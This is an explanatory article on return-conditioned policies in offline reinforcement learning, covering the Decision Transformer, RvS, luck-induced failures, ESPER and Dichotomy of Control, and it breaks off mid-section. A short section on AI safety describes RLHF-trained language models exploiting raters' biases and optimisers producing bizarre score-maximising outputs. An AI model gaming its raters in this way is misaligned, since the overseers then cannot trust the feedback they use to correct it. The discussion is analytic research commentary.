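# Return-conditioned policies and the problem of asking for outcomes

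## Offline reinforcement learning and the idea of asking for a return

A return-conditioned policy is a decision-making program that learns from records of past behaviour, each marked with the total score it earned. It learns to predict the next action in a record from the situation at that moment and the final score. To use it, a user enters a high score, and the program takes the actions it predicts for a record with that score. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning concerned with choosing actions that earn reward, but it trains the program by supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce known answers.

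### The setting

A wheeled robot carries parcels from a mail room to an office on the far side of a building. Its *state* at each moment consists of its position, its battery charge and whether it has a parcel on board. It takes an *action*, such as turning left, and receives a *reward*, a number determined by a rule the designers have set. The reward is −1 for each minute that passes and +20 on delivery. A *trajectory* is the ordered record of states, actions and rewards from one delivery, and the *return* is the sum of those rewards. A six-minute delivery has a return of 14. The *return-to-go* is the sum of the rewards still to come, which is 16 two minutes into that delivery.

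A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). Reinforcement learning usually seeks the policy with the highest average return, usually by trial and error. An agent follows a policy, collects rewards, adjusts the policy slightly and repeats the process.

Sometimes a policy cannot be learned by trial and error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medical treatment, where nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but treatment histories already record what physicians chose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) adds the central bank that cannot try out interest rates for practice and the firm that inherits a decade of transaction logs. *Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from a fixed dataset of this kind, without acting in the environment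 during training. Whatever produced the data is called the *behaviour policy*. It is often a mixture, such as three human operators with different habits and an old navigation program.

Suppose the robot's log holds 100 deliveries, and the only decision that matters is whether to take the corridor or the courtyard from the mail-room door. People get in the way on both routes, so either can be quick or slow.

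| Route | Runs with return 14 | Runs with return 8 | Runs with return 5 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 60 | 0 | 8.9 |
| Courtyard | 20 | 0 | 10 | 11.0 |

### Three ways to use the log

The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*, which imitates all of the logged data. It uses supervised learning to train a model to predict the logged action from the state, and ignores the rewards. The cloned robot takes the corridor 70 per cent of the time and averages a return of 9.5, just as its predecessors did.

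On longer tasks, cloning can fall short even of that. Levine and colleagues give the standard bound, which assumes that the log shows the best action in every state. If the clone errs with probability ε on states like those in the log, the bound on its mistakes over an episode of H steps still grows as H²ε, because one mistake can take it to states outside the log, where it may keep making mistakes. Labelling the best action in the states that the clone itself reaches would reduce the growth to Hε. For a hundred steps and a one per cent error rate, this would lower the bound from a mistake at every step to about one in the whole episode. Getting those labels requires running the policy, which the offline setting forbids.

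A second option, called *percentile cloning* here, is to rank the episodes by return, keep the top X per cent of the data, and imitate only those. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) used it as a baseline in *Decision Transformer*, the paper that made return conditioning widely known. If we keep the top 30 per cent of the robot's runs, only those with return 14 remain, and 20 of them go through the courtyard. The clone therefore takes the courtyard two times in three and averages a return of about 10.3.

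The filter helps more when the quality of the logged behaviour varies widely. Chen and colleagues tested it on simulated walking and running robots, scaling the scores so that an expert would get 100. One dataset for a running robot called HalfCheetah came from the stored experience of an agent still in training, including its early, poor attempts. Cloning all of it scored 4.3, while cloning the top 40 per cent scored 41.1 and the top 10 per cent 40.8. For a walking robot whose data came from a single mediocre policy, the filter made little difference. Cloning everything scored 77.3, and cloning the top 10 per cent scored 78.8. A small X also leaves less data to learn from, and the only way to find the right X is to try out the resulting policies, so Chen and colleagues did not count percentile cloning as a realistic offline method.

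*Value-based methods* are a third approach. They estimate the expected return of each action in each state, usually written Q(s, a), and choose the action with the highest estimate. For the robot's log, these estimates are the averages in the last column of the table, so the robot always takes the courtyard and averages 11.0, the best of the three.

With one decision and plenty of data, nothing more is needed. With many decisions in a row, the best-known value-based method, Q-learning, builds each estimate out of the next one:

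$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here s′ is the next state and γ is a factor, at most 1, that discounts later rewards. Taking the maximum can cause errors when some actions are missing from the log. For example, the building might have a goods lift that no logged run used. The lift is *out of distribution*, meaning that it is unlike anything in the training data, so training does not determine what value the model assigns to it. If that value is too high, the maximum selects it and the update carries it back into the estimates for earlier steps. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions, but the log has no data to answer this one. An agent learning by trial and error would take the lift, receive less reward than estimated and correct the estimate.

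Rawat measured the size of the effect by simulating a shop that sells 30 units of perishable stock over 20 periods and learns its prices from 500 logged episodes. Fitted Q-iteration, a value-based method with no safeguard against overestimation, earned 24.7 per cent of the best possible return. Conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimates for actions that the log hardly covers, earned 92.6 per cent. Plain behaviour cloning earned 96.8 per cent. The logged prices were already sensible (higher when demand was higher), which favours behaviour cloning. Still, fitted Q-iteration's poor result fairly illustrates why researchers looked for a method that avoids the maximum altogether.

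### Label each run, then ask

The fourth way keeps every run and labels each step in the log with the return its trajectory went on to earn. Supervised learning then trains a model to predict the action from the state and the label. At run time no return exists yet, so the user requests one, called the *target return*.

The robot's predictions can be worked out by counting runs. Of the 30 runs that returned 14, 20 went through the courtyard, so a request for 14 sends the robot through the courtyard with probability two thirds. A request for 8 always sends it down the corridor, and a request for 5 always sends it through the courtyard, because only courtyard runs scored that low. Percentile cloning at 30 per cent gives the same probabilities as the request for 14, because both are based on the same runs. Return conditioning, however, uses one model for good, mediocre and bad deliveries and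 keeps the poor runs in the training set, where they may help the model learn what all deliveries have in common.

Ordinary reinforcement learning predicts rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, a technical report with drafts going back to December 2017, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed a general method that instead takes them as input, as part of a command such as "get so much reward within so much time". Any stretch of past experience can serve as a training example for the command it happened to fulfil, and a single trial of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such stretches. Schmidhuber also suggested, as one option, that the agent request twice the largest total reward it had ever achieved, so the practice of asking for more than the data contains goes back to the original proposal.

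Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. They were aware of going against received opinion: Barto and Dietterich had written in 2004, of converting reinforcement learning into supervised learning, "In general, there is no way to do this." Srivastava and colleagues got round the obstacle by changing the goal. Their agent does not try to maximise its return; it tries to follow commands, each of which gives a desired return d and a number of steps h to earn it in. For small problems their "behaviour function" is the robot's fraction again:

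$$B(a \mid s, d, h) = \frac{\text{logged segments from } s \text{ with return } d \text{ and length } h \text{ that begin with } a}{\text{all logged segments from } s \text{ with return } d \text{ and length } h}$$

If no segment matches the command, the fraction is zero over zero, which is undefined. Srivastava and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to approximate the fraction. They hoped the network would learn regularities and extend them, as someone who has hit a ball a few times can guess that hitting it harder will make it go faster.

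On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, Srivastava and colleagues gave one trained agent a range of desired returns and averaged the results of 100 episodes for each. The desired and obtained returns had a correlation of about 0.98, although some other agents did not produce very low returns when given them as targets. This is decent evidence that the desired return steers behaviour, at least on a task with limited randomness and for returns the agent had met during training.

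Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, arrived at nearly the same algorithm in the same month. Their explanation is probably the clearest: a mediocre run, though a poor example of how to maximise reward, is a perfect example of how to earn the reward it got. They tried two labels, the return and the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action turned out than the average outcome expected from that state. The advantage worked better, but they acknowledged that their method was still significantly worse than the best reinforcement learning of the day. Both teams found that a network can learn to ignore the request when it is just another number given alongside the state, and both got much better results from designs in which the request multiplies signals inside the network.

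Both of these systems gathered their own data, so neither was offline. Each repeatedly requested a return, acted, stored the result under the return it actually obtained, and retrained. Srivastava and colleagues set the requests between the average return of the best episodes so far and one standard deviation above it, so the agent kept trying to do slightly better than its best results and then learned from what happened. Some of the improvement came from this new data rather than from the return labels.

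The Decision Transformer does not use the loop. Chen and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, on fixed logs written as sequences of return-to-go, state and action. In their opening illustration, the log consists of random walks on a small graph, with a penalty for every step short of the goal. When steered towards the highest returns, the model produced shortest paths, though the log contained no expert demonstrations. This is appealing for offline learning because good behaviour seems to come from aimless data, without value estimates or a maximum over untried actions.

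*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the Decision Transformer as the most representative method of its kind, and describes successors that replace the raw return with value estimates. A current textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), classifies such methods as "reinforcement learning via supervised learning" and gives the same motive as the 2019 papers, which is to make use of suboptimal demonstrations. Adding a return label does not always help, though. In Rawat's pricing simulation, a small return-conditioned network reached 97.0 per cent of the optimum and a Decision Transformer reached 96.3, while plain cloning reached 96.8 without any label.

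### The attraction for AI safety

Return-conditioned policies also interested people concerned about the safety of capable AI systems. Marks (2022), in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, compares two ways of producing a picture of a cat. Adjusting an image to maximise a classifier's "cat" output produces a mess of whiskers, ears and fur, while a model trained on captioned pictures and asked for one captioned "cat" produces something that looks like a cat. Marks suggests that actions work the same way. An agent that searches for whatever maximises a score may find something bizarre, whereas an agent that imitates people who scored well should do roughly what they did. It would also inherit preferences that nobody wrote into the reward. If the people in the data never knock over vases, the imitator is unlikely to, even if the reward function doesn't penalise it.

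*Take 13 RLHF bad conditioning good* (Steiner, 2022) makes a related case for language models. The usual way of training them on human ratings pushes them towards the highest rating available, even where that means exploiting the raters' biases. A model that has learned what text goes with what rating can instead be asked for a high score that people still regularly get.

Both authors qualified their claims. Marks described the safety arguments as somewhere between suggestive sketches and attempts to justify an intuition. Marks also expected such agents to stay near the level of the best humans in the data unless further training on their own output carried them past it, which might remove the safety benefit. Steiner conceded that a conditioned model still exploits its raters somewhat, and does so more as the requested score becomes more extreme. Another essay, *Quantilizers and Generative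 Models*, was more pessimistic, arguing that any power gained by filtering or conditioning reduces safety.

Much also depends on what "a high score" means. Marks distinguished a fixed number that the user would be happy with, a percentile of the scores seen so far, and an exponential tilt towards higher scores. Marks preferred the percentile, as a version of a quantilizer (an agent that samples from the top fraction of a trusted distribution). The exponential tilt seemed uncomfortably close to an optimiser.

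The vase argument depends on what is in the log. Marks had human demonstrations in mind, but Chen and colleagues took their Atari data from a software agent that was learning the games, so those data contain no human restraint for a policy to learn. Even with a human log, the data determine which behaviour goes with the requested return. When the operator asks the delivery robot for a return of 14, it averages 10.3, because the request selects a route but cannot clear people out of the way. If the quickest drivers in the log had forced their way through the crowd, the same request would produce that kind of driving. This raises the question of when asking for an outcome yields the behaviour that the asker wanted.

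## What a return-conditioned policy computes

Whether a request produces the outcome the asker wanted depends on what the trained policy computes. The Decision Transformer is a good place to start because its parts are simple and many later designs change only one or two of them.

### The Decision Transformer step by step

The labels come first. Chen and colleagues label every step t of every logged trajectory with its return-to-go, R̂ₜ. In the robot's six-minute delivery, with one step per minute, the labels run 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19. They rise because each minute's penalty drops out of the sum once the minute has passed. The trajectory then becomes one long sequence:

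$$\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots, \hat R_T, s_T, a_T$$

Raw rewards would fit into the sequence just as well, but they record what past actions earned, and the user wants to specify future rewards.

Each entry in the sequence is a token, the unit that a transformer processes. A learned linear map turns each return, state or action into a vector of fixed length, except that a small image network encodes game screens. The model then adds the same vector, which encodes the step's position in the episode, to all three tokens of a step. The network receives only the last K steps, or 3K tokens, as its context window. Chen and colleagues set K to 20 for the running robots and to 30 or 50 for Atari games. The network predicts aₜ at the position of sₜ, where it has access to the current return-to-go and state but not the action.

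Training reduces the error between predicted and logged actions. For discrete actions, the error is the cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the logged action. For continuous actions, such as motor torques, it is the mean squared error. Each step is labelled with its run's return, but the loss weights steps from low-return and high-return runs equally, so it does not favour high returns. The user asks for a high return only at run time, by supplying a target return.

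```
TRAINING
for every step t of every logged trajectory:
    R[t] = r[t] + r[t+1] + ... + r[T]
repeat:
    draw a stretch of K consecutive steps from the log
    predict each action from the returns-to-go and states
        up to that step and the actions before it
    adjust the network to reduce the prediction error

RUNNING
R = target return;  s = starting state;  history = empty
until the episode ends:
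    a = predicted action, given recent history, R and s
    take action a;  receive reward r and next state s'
    add (R, s, a) to history
    R = R - r;  s = s'
```

The subtraction in the last line keeps the request consistent with the training labels. If a robot starts with a target of 14 and loses a point each minute, its target rises to 15, then 16, as the labels do in a six-minute run. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as closed-loop control, because each new prediction depends on the rewards and states that have occurred so far, rather than on a complete plan made at the start. The loop can also raise the target above what the robot can still earn. If people delay the robot and it is still on its way after six minutes, its target has risen to 20, but the most it can still earn is 19.

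Shortening the context window can greatly reduce performance. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, cutting the window to a single step reduced the score on Breakout from 267.5 to 73.9 and on Pong from 106.1 to 2.5. This was unexpected, because each state already contained several successive screens. Chen and colleagues suggest that the log mixes many policies and that the recent steps help the network identify which policy was acting, but they did not test this explanation directly.

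The older returns-to-go in the window seem to matter less. Two successive ones differ by exactly the reward received between them, so the series amounts to the latest return-to-go plus a list of past rewards. In the standard mathematical treatment of problems with hidden states, observations and actions already carry everything relevant about the past. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore removed the returns from the sequence and applied only the latest one, just before the action prediction. The resulting smaller model outperformed the original on the running robots. The same group's follow-up, *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), qualifies the argument by noting that a sudden change in reward can reveal an event that the recorded state misses. Its best results on the harder tasks with a simulated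 hand generally came from a design that used all the returns in the window.

### The policy learned from unlimited data

Suppose the log is unlimited and the network is flexible enough to fit it exactly. Over the logged steps in state s with return-to-go g, the cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability of each action equals its share of those steps. The trained policy is therefore P(a | s, g), the same fraction that came from counting deliveries in the robot's log.

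Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to split this fraction into parts. Among all steps in state s, the share with both action a and return g is β(a | s) · P(g | s, a), where β is the behaviour policy. Dividing by the share of steps with return g gives the learned policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s) \cdot \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

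The factor β(a | s) is how often the behaviour policy takes action a in state s. The fraction is how often the return g follows that action in that state, divided by how often it follows that state overall. If the operators took a route 20 per cent of the time, and the return was twice as common on that route as on average, the learned policy takes the route 40 per cent of the time. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula for continuous returns, with probability densities replacing the two probabilities in the fraction. For the Decision Transformer, s stands for everything in the context window, not just the current state.

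P(g | s, a) also depends on what the behaviour policy did after the action. A good turning scores badly if the operators who took it usually dawdled afterwards.

### Three actions at a closed door

Suppose the robot meets a closed door. In the log, the operators waited for someone to open it 60 per cent of the time, took another corridor 30 per cent, and pressed the door's button 10 per cent. To keep the table short, we assume the return-to-go from here is always 8, 12 or 16, meaning the parcel arrives after 12, 8 or 4 more minutes.

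| Action | Frequency β | Chance of 8 | Chance of 12 | Chance of 16 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 10.4 |
| Go round | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 12.0 |
| Press button | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 14.0 |
| All logged runs | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 11.2 |

For the button and a target of 16, the formula gives 0.10 × 0.60 / 0.18, or one third. The other entries follow in the same way:

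| Target return | Wait | Go round | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

As the target rises, the policy becomes less likely to wait and more likely to press the button, but even at the highest target the three actions are only equally likely. Pressing the button makes a return of 16 six times as likely as waiting does, but the operators waited six times as often, so the two effects cancel. If later behaviour stays as it was in the log, the policy with a target of 16 averages about 12.1, compared with 11.2 for the operators and 14.0 for a value-based method, which would always press the button.

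If the unused goods lift is beside this door, its frequency is zero, so the formula assigns it zero probability at every target that appears in the log. The formula therefore cannot overvalue the lift, as Q-learning might, but it also excludes the lift when it is the fastest way.

Real networks only approximate this formula. A network that chooses from a list of actions usually gives each one at least a tiny probability, even if nobody took it. Training with squared error causes a larger departure, because the prediction that minimises it is the average of the logged actions. If half of the runs that returned 16 swerved left round a pillar and half swerved right, the average action is to drive straight into the pillar, which no operator did. Chen and colleagues used squared error for the running robots, so the formula does not describe those policies exactly. A network can avoid the averaging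 by dividing the range of actions into intervals and giving each its own probability. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) found that this matched or beat a single bell curve over actions on a set of simulated goal-reaching tasks.

### The same policy without a transformer

The formula doesn't require a transformer; any network that approximates the fraction well enough will do. Emmons and colleagues built their version of RvS (reinforcement learning via supervised learning) from an ordinary feedforward network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. The network has no context window. It takes the current state and the requested outcome as input and outputs an action.

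Their return label is the average reward per step over the rest of the episode. They divide the total remaining reward by the number of steps a full-length episode would have left, even if the episode ended early. A robot that falls over after a few good steps gets a low label because the missing steps count as zero reward.

On the running and walking robots, this network averaged 54.7 points, compared with 57.0 for the Decision Transformer. Networks larger than those common in reinforcement learning generally did better, perhaps because one network has to hold a different policy for every possible request. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to limit overfitting, improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others.

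Chen and colleagues had also tried a simple network without history on Atari games and found it worse than the transformer. Emmons and colleagues did not test Atari, so the two findings are compatible. Emmons and colleagues' finding still weakens the idea, common after the 2019 experiments, that a return supplied as just another input will always have too little effect, because the network's capacity may have been part of the problem.

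### Two questions that sound alike

At the closed door, a user who wants a return of 16 needs the action that makes that return most likely. Comparing P(g | s, a) across the actions shows that this is the button. A return-conditioned policy instead computes how likely each action is, given that the return was 16. That probability also depends on how common each action was, and here it is the same for all three actions. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) describes this mismatch as the difference between the prediction objective that training optimises and the control objective that the user cares about.

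Conditioning on success can fall far short of the best policy even in a trivial problem. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) considers two levers that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and a log in which each was pulled half the time. Of the logged successes, 50.5 per cent came from the better lever, so a policy conditioned on success pulls it 50.5 per cent of the time. The success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is one per cent of the available improvement. More data would not help, because these figures already assume that the log's probabilities are known exactly. The same data is enough to identify the better lever and pull it every time.

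Russo also gives an exact expression for the gain. Let Q(s, a) be the chance of success after action a, and let V(s) be the average chance in that state under the behaviour policy. The formula then selects each action with probability β(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s). If later behaviour stays as logged, the new chance of success is the sum of β · Q² / V over the actions, and the relative gain is

$$\frac{1}{V(s)}\left(\sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)^2}{V(s)} - V(s)\right) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a \sim \beta}\,[Q(s,a)]}{V(s)^2}$$

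The gain is large only if the logged actions differ much in their chances of success. In the two-lever example, they barely differ. In the door example, if a return of 16 counts as success, the chance of success rises from 0.18 to 0.30, a relative gain of two thirds, though always pressing the button would raise it to 0.60.

Russo proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate over a whole episode. The conditioned policy is also the best improvement within a certain distance of the behaviour policy, to a first-order approximation that ignores how the new policy changes which states come up. The data determine that distance, and its measure penalises putting much weight on actions that were rare in the log. This is fairly strong reassurance, but only about the chance of the event the user conditioned on. A user who cares about the average return has a different objective,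 and when luck affects outcomes, a higher chance of that event may not mean a higher average return.

The comparison is also with β, the average behaviour across the whole log. If the policy that collected the data already responded to requests, β averages its behaviour over all those requests. Eysenbach and colleagues construct a two-task problem in which this averaging lowers the return more than conditioning raises it, so the retrained policy's return is about 13 per cent lower than that of the policy that collected the data. Repeatedly collecting data and retraining, as the 2019 systems do, therefore does not guarantee improvement.

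### When both questions have the same answer

Sometimes it makes no difference which question the policy answers. One example is the shortest-path illustration by Chen and colleagues, which uses a random graph of 20 nodes joined by one-way links and a log of 1,000 random walks of ten steps each. Each step has a reward of −1, so the return-to-go is minus the number of steps remaining.

Suppose the goal is three links away. A return of −3 is possible only if the next step leads to a node two links from the goal. For every other step, P(−3 | s, a) is zero, so the formula gives that step zero probability, however often the random walks took it. The reward of −1 then changes the target to −2, and the next choice works the same way. If each of the three nodes on the path has two exits and only one is right, a random walk takes the shortest path one time in eight, while the conditioned policy takes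 it every time.

Chen and colleagues did not tell the model the length of the shortest path. They had it predict returns-to-go as well as actions, and multiplied its predicted return probabilities by a weighting that strongly favoured short paths. The target was therefore a high return that the model still predicted to be possible from the current node. The resulting paths were close to the optimal length. Some followed a stretch of a logged walk, but 15.8 per cent appeared in no single walk and combined segments of several. In their other experiments, they dropped the weighting and set the initial target by hand.

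The two answers agree here because the target is the best return possible. If the user asked for −5 from the same node, the policy would give weight to any step that can begin a five-step route, and it would take a detour to match that return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove more generally that the exact policy is optimal if every action has a fixed outcome, the behaviour policy has some chance of obtaining the best possible return from each starting state, and the user asks for exactly that return and lowers the target by each reward received. When outcomes are fixed, any action that was ever followed by the best possible return is optimal, so it does not matter how often each of these actions appears in the log.

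## Luck: why asking for a high return can select bad gambles

Asking for the best possible return is safe when every action has a fixed outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, a high return in the log may come from a good decision or from a poor one followed by good luck, and a return-conditioned policy imitates both.

### A bad gamble that more data cannot correct

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can’t Count on Luck*, illustrate the problem with a task that lasts a single step. The agent has three actions, and a random policy tries each of them equally often. A typical log of 600 episodes would look like this:

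| Action | Returns over 200 tries | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Large gamble | 5 in 100 tries, −15 in 100 | −5 |
| Small gamble | 1 in 100 tries, −6 in 100 | −2.5 |
| Sure payment | 1 in all 200 | 1 |

Suppose the user asks for a return of 1. Of the 300 episodes that returned 1, 200 took the sure payment and 100 took the small gamble and won. The policy therefore gambles a third of the time and averages a return of ⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1, or −0.17. A log of six million episodes would have the same proportions, so more data would not change this average.

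Asking for 5 is worse, because only the large gamble ever paid 5. The policy therefore always takes that gamble and averages −5, while the random policy that produced the log averaged −2.17. Asking for either of the remaining returns, −6 or −15, also makes the policy always take a gamble. No target in the log makes it take the sure payment every time.

The problem is that the labels separate an action's wins from its losses. The 100 losing small gambles are labeled −6, so they don't affect what the policy does when the user asks for a return of 1. A value-based method averages the wins and losses together and so gives the gamble a low value. Percentile cloning is no safer here than return conditioning, because the top sixth of this log consists entirely of large gambles that won.

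This is consistent with Russo's proof that exact conditioning never lowers the chance of the requested event. Requesting 5 raises the chance of getting 5 from one sixth to one half, but it also raises the chance of losing 15 by the same amount.

A high target can still help up to a point. Russo gives an example with 100 actions whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action averages 0.9 and rarely strays far from it. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards tend to fall near 0 or near 1. If the log contains all 100 equally often, imitating only the episodes that scored above 0.8 raises the good action's share from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. Imitating only those above 0.99 cuts its share to about 0.2 per cent, because the volatile actions score above 0.99 several times as often as the good one. As a user raises the target, the results would improve and then get worse, and it is hard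 to tell where they start getting worse without running the policy.

### How far the result can fall short

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between the return requested and the return obtained. Their Theorem 1 is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

Here f(s₁) is the target return from starting state s₁, and the expectation averages it over starting states. J(π_f) is the average return that the policy obtains when given those targets. H is the number of steps in an episode, and each step has a reward between 0 and 1. The theorem rests on three assumptions, which also define ε and α:

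- **Near determinism.** Each action in each state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and the probability of anything else is at most ε. The starting state may still be random.
- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the behaviour policy obtains the target return with probability at least α.
- **Consistency.** The target falls by each reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer's loop.

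The 1/α term is the interesting one. Suppose that lucky accidents occur in 1 per cent of logged runs. If half of all runs reach the target, accidents can account for at most 2 per cent of those successes. If only 1 per cent of runs reach the target, accidents may account for all of them. Rare returns are therefore the ones most likely to owe something to luck. (They are also hard to learn from for a separate reason, which is that the log holds few examples of them.)

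In a ten-step episode with ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2 when the return coverage is 0.1. When the coverage is 0.01, the bound rises to 10.2, which guarantees nothing because the largest possible return is 10. The theorem also guarantees nothing in the gambling task, where ε is one half.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also construct small examples to check whether the bound is too pessimistic. In one, the first action always gives a return of 0.99, while the second gives 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The log contains both equally often. If a user asks for a return of 1, the policy always takes the second action and averages 0.01. Asking for 0.99 solves the problem, so a careful user could attribute the failure to the choice of target.

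Choosing a better target does not always help. Imagine a good lever that pays 1 with probability 0.99 and a poor lever that pays 1 with probability 0.01. Otherwise they pay nothing. The behaviour policy pulls the good lever only 1 per cent of the time:

| Lever | Pulls in the log | Paid 1 | Paid 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Poor | 9,900 | 99 | 9,801 |

Each lever produced half of the payments, so a request for 1 makes the policy choose between them at random and average 0.5. The only other return in the log is 0, and asking for that selects the poor lever almost every time. No target return produces an average close to the best policy's 0.99.

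This example is more damaging than the gambling task because its environment is almost deterministic. Replacing 0.01 with one in a million leaves the policy's average at 0.5, because the return coverage shrinks along with the randomness. A little randomness can do a lot of harm if the behaviour policy rarely made the good choice. The value-based bound that Brandfonbrener and colleagues use for comparison does not require near determinism or a well-chosen target, but it does require a model class that can represent the result of every value update. That is harder to check than the ordinary assumption that a network can fit the data.

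### Which requests a policy can meet

Paster and colleagues approached the problem from the other side and worked out which requests a policy can meet every time. Let z be any outcome that one can read off a finished trajectory, such as its return, its final state or the route it took. They call z *consistently achievable* if the policy produces z in every episode in which the user asks for it. With unlimited data, and for outcomes that occur in the log, they prove that this happens exactly when

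$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, z)$$

at every step. The left side is the probability of the next state given everything that has happened so far. The right side is the same probability among trajectories that ended in z. When the two are equal, knowing that z occurred reveals nothing about how the environment's chance events turned out.

The small gamble fails this test. It wins half the time, but among episodes that returned 1 it won every time. The policy learns from those episodes, yet still faces even odds when it acts. As Russo writes, imitating successful actions "cannot re-create the luck". For the delivery robot, a return of 14 also fails, because a six-minute delivery is evidence that people kept out of the way. "Go through the courtyard" passes, since the robot can do that whoever is standing there.

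The original version of this theorem had a weaker condition, which involved only the current state and action rather than the whole history, and it covered policies without memory. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample in a deterministic environment. An agent chooses left or right twice, and the log contains all four combinations equally often. Let z be "the same choice both times". In the trajectories with that outcome, the first choice is left half the time, and so is the second. A policy without memory therefore picks at random both times and fails half the time, while a policy that remembers its first choice repeats it. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem to require memory and the full history, though they report that policies without memory work well in practice.

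### ESPER: averaging the luck out of the labels

The average return of a way of behaving can pass the test even when individual returns fail it because luck contributed to them. In the gambling task, one could label every small gamble with its average return, −2.5, whether it won or lost. A request for 1 would then match only the sure payment. On longer tasks, nobody knows in advance which trajectories to average together, so Paster and colleagues designed ESPER ("environment-stochasticity-independent representations") to learn how to group them. It has three phases.

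1. **Cluster the trajectories.** One network reads each trajectory and assigns it to a cluster. Another predicts each action from the state and the cluster. A third predicts each next state from the trajectory so far and the cluster.
2. **Average the returns.** A further network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. **Train the policy.** An ordinary return-conditioned policy learns from the log, with these averages replacing the actual returns.

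The clustering is *adversarial*, meaning that two networks train against each other. Write c for the cluster. Training adjusts the clustering network to reduce

$$-\beta_{\text{act}} \log P(a_t \mid s_t, c) \; + \; \beta_{\text{adv}} \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t, c)$$

while the network that predicts next states trains to make the second probability as high as it can. The two β values set the balance between the terms. Suppose that one cluster held only winning small gambles. The cluster would then give away the next state, the predictor would learn to use it, and the second term would push the clustering network to mix losing gambles in. On its own, that term would be satisfied by one giant cluster. The first term prevents this by rewarding clusters that reveal how the agent behaved.

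Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the gambling task and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block in the right-hand column. Half of the log comes from a strong player that makes occasional random moves, and half from a reckless one that plays only in the right-hand column, which wins only if the opponent fails to block. Wins by either player match a request for a win. In 2048, a sliding puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, the agent earns 1 for making a tile worth 128. The comparison includes conservative Q-learning (CQL), a value-based method. The scores are each method's best average, and the maximum is 1.

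| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for return conditioning is doubtful. Paster and colleagues report 0.80 in their main results but write elsewhere that the agent cannot get above 0.2. A simpler network scored 0.24 in a separate test. ESPER wins whichever figure is right, but whether return conditioning beats CQL on this game depends on the figure.

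The results on 2048 are clearer. Training on all five million logged steps instead of a small fraction did not improve return conditioning, which still won at most about 60 per cent of games. Unlike ordinary return conditioning, ESPER responded to the target return as a user would want, with its win rate rising from about 30 per cent to 80 as the target rose.

The size of ESPER's advantage is uncertain. Paster and colleagues built all three tasks to expose the problem and ran each method with only three random seeds. They tuned ESPER's settings for each task but used a software library's default version of CQL. The gambling task does provide a direct check of the theory. When they trained ESPER with different settings, the agents did worse whenever the clusters helped the network predict next states, as expected if luck had leaked into the labels.

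On the standard simulated robots, whose movements involve almost no chance, ESPER and the Decision Transformer performed similarly overall. The theory predicts this, because when the next state is certain, clustering has no luck to remove and each trajectory can keep its own return.

### Dichotomy of Control: learning what to ask for

Yang and colleagues had two further objections to ESPER. Its clustering removes information about random next states but not about random rewards. It also gives the same label to very different behaviours that happen to have the same average return, so the policy may blend them. Their own method, Dichotomy of Control, replaces the return with a learned summary of the trajectory's future, again written z. The policy learns to imitate the logged actions given z, subject to two constraints:

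$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid h_t, s_t, a_t) = 0 \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, s_t, a_t) = 0$$

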